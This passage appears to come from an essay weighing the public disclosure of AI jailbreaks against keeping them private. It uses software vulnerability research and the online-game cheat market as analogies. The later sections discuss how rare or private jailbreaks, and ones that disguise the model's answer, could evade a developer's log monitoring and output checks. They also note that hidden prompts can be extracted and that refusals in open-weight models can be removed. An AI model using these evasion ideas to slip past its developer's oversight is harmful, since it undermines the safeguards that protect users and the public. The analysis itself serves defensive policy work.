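Software defenders now rely less on severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that fixing flaws by score alone was no better than choosing them at random. A newer system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 inputs, many of them about actual attacks. The US government now tells its agencies to patch some flaws within three days if there is evidence of exploitation or if attacks are easy to automate. An AI developer could use its logs to repeat the study by Bilge and Dumitras for jailbreaks. When a jailbreak became public, the developer could search old conversations for it and its close variants,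 then compare how many people used it before and after. This would directly measure how much protection secrecy had given. The developer would need to keep its logs long enough, because the average secret exploit in the software study was in use for more than ten months, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

### When publishing helps defenders more

The usual arguments for publishing jailbreaks come from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agree that these arguments are often right for software but doubt that they apply to AI. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and critics used these arguments against the delay.

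They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

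Software flaws usually do well on this test because attackers have a fair chance of finding them independently, and makers can often write a patch in weeks and deliver it over the internet. Door locks do badly because their flaws can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

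Publishing a discovery helps attackers of intermediate skill much more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". Experts could have made the discovery themselves, and some beginners can't use it even after reading about it. Ready-made code widens the zone to include people with very little skill. The removal of refusals from open-weight models followed this pattern closely, and the tool Heretic widened the zone to include almost anyone.

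The two researchers also reject the common excuse that another team would soon have published the same thing. If every team reasoned this way, all of them would publish. They think researchers should instead ask what they would want everyone in the field to do. This objection only partly applies to Zou and colleagues' defence of releasing their attack strings. The determined teams they had in mind might include attackers, and attackers' own discoveries are a reason to publish.

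Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research will increase misuse more often in AI than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits people's habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software patch can't fix. This reason applies less well to jailbreaks of hosted models, which the developer can change centrally. It applies strongly to open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

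Even for hosted models, much of the defensive benefit of disclosure comes from telling the developer, which can be done privately. Publication adds more when the developer doesn't respond to private reports. Even then, the finder can often leave out the working prompt, which for a while keeps the least skilled attackers from using the jailbreak.

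## Cheats for online games

Players of online shooting games can buy cheats that aim their weapons for them or show opponents through walls. As with software exploits, a few skilled people do the difficult work and everyone else uses the result. *GAN-Aimbots* (2022) points out that all players of a game run the same code, so once one person creates and shares a cheat, the rest can use it.

The trade in cheats is mostly open, which makes it easier to study than criminal forums. In its private tier, sellers limit the number of buyers so that anti-cheat teams don't notice the cheat. If this works, it is a problem for the low-discoverability defence, because having few users limits a technique's harm but also delays the fix.

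### Free, paid and private cheats

| Type | Typical price | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Free public cheat | Nothing | Anyone who finds the download |
| Paid subscription | $10 to $240 a month | Anyone who pays |
| Private cheat | $200 to $500 | A few buyers whom the seller has checked |

Anti-cheat teams can download a free cheat as easily as players can, so it tends not to work for long. Subscriptions to paid cheats fund the updates that keep them working. In 2022 a seller told Jack Rhysider, who makes the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that he had to keep developing new cheats because game developers were always patching their games. An actor read the seller's lines, which Rhysider had combined from chats with several people. The seller charged $29.99 for seven days of a cheat for the survival game DayZ. A licence key tied the cheat to one computer, so customers couldn't pass it on.

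Eugen Harton, who used to work on DayZ, told Rhysider about cheats that went to only 10, 20 or 30 people. Some of the sellers asked for identity documents, with good reason, because Harton's team was posing as customers to take the cheats apart. One seller identified the team by sending them a program that secretly copied their Skype files. People in the cheating community also sometimes gave private cheats to the studio, perhaps to ruin a competitor.

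The private tier seems to have lasted. The blog post *On non technical video games cheat mitigations* says that public ways around anti-cheat software have become rarer while private ones flourish. Riot Games, the company behind League of Legends and Valorant, still has a team that infiltrates cheat communities and studies how cheat developers work, according to Techedt's *How Riot Games is tackling the rise of video game cheaters*.

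### What cheats cost and how often they work

Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) give the best figures on the market for paid cheats in *Anti-Cheat*, a study led from the University of Birmingham. They found 80 websites selling cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. To estimate sales, they multiplied each site's monthly visits by 0.7% to 4%, the usual share of visits to an online shop that end in a purchase. This gave 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

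The true figures may be near the top of these ranges or above them. Court records showed that one site sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the method predicted at most 3,699. The estimate also leaves out free cheats, sales through forums and Asian sites, so it misses much of the private tier.

Collins and colleagues found no scams or malware on the popular sites, which is very different from the market for criminal chatbots. Selling cheats is legal in most countries, so sellers can take credit cards, publish customer reviews and build a reputation. They also have more to gain from renewals than from cheating the cheaters. (Less popular sellers may be worse. Rhysider describes one whose program reportedly stole customers' logins.)

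The researchers then tested how well 11 games resisted cheating. They ran 14 experiments on each game, such as altering its files or injecting code, and ranked the games by how many attempts the anti-cheat software stopped and how severe the penalties were. They also recorded cheat prices on 21 sites and monitored the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to see how often each cheat was available.

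| Game | Strength of defences (1 is strongest) | Cheats followed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | 2 | 29 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | 9 | 87.7% |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | 10 | 73.8% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 | 11 | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 3 | 98.0% |

Cheats for games with stronger defences tended to cost more (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect match) and to be available for less time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats. Collins and colleagues suggest that strong defences make cheats more expensive to develop and that sellers pass on the cost.

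That explanation is plausible, but 0.948 probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is. It is based on only 11 games, and the researchers averaged each game's prices because they varied so much between sites that they obscured the pattern. The availability figures also depend on what sellers chose to report. Even so, price and downtime together seem to give outsiders a reasonable way to judge a game's defences without attacking it.

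Hughes and colleagues suggested tracking the prices of AI services that make nude images. They could also track downtime by recording how many days a month each service works.

Downtime also overstates how well defences stop a persistent buyer. Every game except Rainbow Six Siege had at least one cheat available throughout the time the researchers followed the game, so a Valorant player whose cheat stopped working could have switched to another seller.

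More recent reports agree that strong defences don't end cheating. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) concludes that such defences make cheating more expensive and less convenient. GamesRadar's *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta* reports that cheaters appeared in large numbers right after the first day of the game's public testing in 2025. It also repeats the $73 million figure, which is based on web traffic from autumn 2023. It is unclear whether a newer estimate exists.

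### Whether players learn cheating from each other

Friends may be one reason players start looking for cheats. Blackburn, Simha and colleagues (2011), in *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network*, collected data on about 12.5 million accounts on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Steam permanently marks the profiles of players it catches cheating, and 720,469 of the accounts had this mark.

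For each of four 180-day periods, the researchers compared the players whose marks appeared in that period with an equal number of randomly chosen players without one. The new cheaters already had more cheaters among their friends when the period began. The study doesn't give a single effect size for this difference, and it can't show that the friends were the cause. People who are willing to cheat may like each other's company. They may also live where cheating is common, since 12.4% of players in the Nordic countries had a mark, compared with 3.9% in the United States.

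One way around this problem is to study people who meet by chance. Zuo, Gandy and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Apples Spoil the Fun*, followed 167,432 Steam players through 32 days of matches. About 2.7% of those who played alongside one cheating teammate were later caught cheating, compared with about 26% of those who had two. Among players who faced cheating opponents, the figure was about 2% to 3%, whether they faced one or two.

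Zuo and colleagues conclude that teammates have far more influence than opponents. But friends who already cheat together can join the same team, which would produce the same result even without influencing each other. The researchers accept that their assumptions overestimate influence, and they argue against this explanation mainly by citing studies of students. Their much lower figures for opponents are more believable.

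Kim and Tsvetkova (2020), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, dealt with the problem more carefully. They analysed 1,146,941 matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. Nearly two million players took part in these matches on one South Korean service in March 2019, and the company banned 6,161 of them for cheating. The game chooses opponents at random and they are unlikely to meet again, so revenge on a particular cheater is an unlikely motive.

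The researchers counted how often a player started cheating within seven days of seeing someone cheat or being killed by a cheater. They then made 1,000 altered versions of the data, keeping every match and team but shuffling which honest players had been the victims and witnesses. In these versions, friends who cheat because they are alike still play together, and people who play all day still do. If the real data contain more such cases than nearly all the altered versions, encountering a cheater probably influenced whether a player started cheating.

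Seeing cheaters and being killed by them had a detectable effect only in combination, and the evidence was strongest for players who had experienced both more than once. This method can't measure the size of the effect, but Kim and Tsvetkova say it is clearly weak. Cheaters killed 286,914 players that month, so even if every banned player had started cheating for this reason, only about 2% of the victims would have reacted that way. That is a rough upper limit, and the real one is somewhat higher because some cheaters escape detection. The dates are also uncertain because the researchers had to estimate when each player began cheating. For about 70% of the cheaters, their estimate was two days before the ban.

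A PUBG player killed by a cheater learns that cheating works but still has to find a seller, pay and risk a ban. In the prompt-injection game Tensor Trust, by contrast, players could read the full text of an attack that had just robbed them, so they often reused it. This suggests that sharing a jailbreak prompt spreads the technique much more than sharing a screenshot of a forbidden answer, although a screenshot may lead some people to look for a prompt.

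### Why scarcity can make a cheat last longer

Anti-cheat teams have more chances to notice a popular cheat because more players report it and more copies are available to study. But acting against cheaters also gives away information. In */dev* (2020), mirageofpenguins wrote of Riot's anti-cheat work, "Every hammer we swing is a signal to cheaters." Riot therefore banned the most noticeable cheaters first and added random delays for the others, to make it harder for cheat makers to work out how their cheats had been detected.

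Riot's figures also show that cheating fell as cheats became scarcer. In April 2016, when five suppliers were openly distributing cheats for League of Legends, 4.4% of ranked games on the worst day had a cheater. By early 2020, the larger suppliers had stopped trying to avoid detection, smaller private ones were charging up to $300, and fewer than 0.25% of games had a cheater. Scarcity doesn't explain the whole decline, since better defences drove the cheats underground, but the average player was clearly better off.

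Scarcity may not reduce the total use of a particular cheat. Suppose each user has a monthly chance q, say 1%, of exposing the cheat through a report, a detection or a sale to an undercover buyer. With n users, the cheat stays undiscovered for an average of 1/(nq) months. Multiplying by n gives the total use before discovery, 1/q, which doesn't depend on the number of users.

A cheat with 20 users would last five months, and one with 2,000 users would last about a day and a half. In both cases, players would get 100 user-months of use before the developer found the cheat.

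The advantage of scarcity comes while the developer is fixing the problem. If the fix takes a week (a quarter of a month), 2,000 users add another 500 user-months of use, while 20 users add only five.

| | Use before discovery | Use during the repair | Total user-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 users, 1% monthly chance each | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 20 users, 1% monthly chance each | 100 | 5 | 105 |
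| 20 carefully checked users, 0.1% monthly chance each | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |

The last row shows what identity checks could do. If they make each buyer ten times less likely to give the cheat away, 20 people could get more use out of it than 2,000 people get out of the public one. But that would take over four years, and few cheats could survive that long, because ordinary game updates break even cheats that nobody has discovered. Half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues tracked for one game went down within a day of an update.

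These numbers are invented, and no published study seems to have measured how long private cheats last. The belief that they last longer comes from people who sell them or hunt for them. It is very plausible, but sellers also use it to justify their prices.

### Private jailbreaks compared with private cheats

The calculation treats every month of use as equally harmful. That is roughly right for cheats, because even a very good one only spoils the matches its owner plays in, but it is a poor assumption for jailbreaks. Most of the 2,000 people using a public jailbreak may be curious or bored, while 20 people who passed a seller's checks and paid hundreds of dollars probably have a purpose. If one of those 20 wants help with a weapon, the harm could be serious even though so few people have the technique.

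On the other hand, AI developers are in a much better position to notice a rare technique. A cheat runs hidden on the player's own computer, so studios have to buy copies. Anyone who uses a jailbreak prompt on a hosted model sends the developer its full text, so even a jailbreak with one user stays in the logs for as long as the developer keeps them.

The developer still has to recognise a jailbreak when someone uses it. If the developer mainly waits for reports or looks for prompts that many accounts repeat, a rare jailbreak is harder to find, just as a private cheat is. Discord users who asked each other in 2023 not to post a prompt publicly were apparently relying on this. The number of users matters much less if the developer checks each answer for dangerous content. However, a jailbreak that also disguises the answer could pass this check, and being rare would then help it again.

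A jailbreak is probably harder to keep scarce than a cheat. A licence key can stop a customer from sharing a cheat, but a prompt is text that anyone who has it can paste into a message. Hiding the prompt behind a chatbot often fails too, and researchers have obtained such prompts by asking the chatbot for them.

Riot's trick of delaying bans is also less useful to AI developers. A studio can let a weak cheater carry on for a few weeks because the harm is limited to some unfair matches. An AI developer that left a jailbreak working for that long to find everyone using it might learn a lot about a group of scammers, but the risk would be indefensible if the users were asking about nerve agents.

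Limiting how many people have a jailbreak does not make it last longer on an open-weight model, because it keeps working on existing copies however many people use it.
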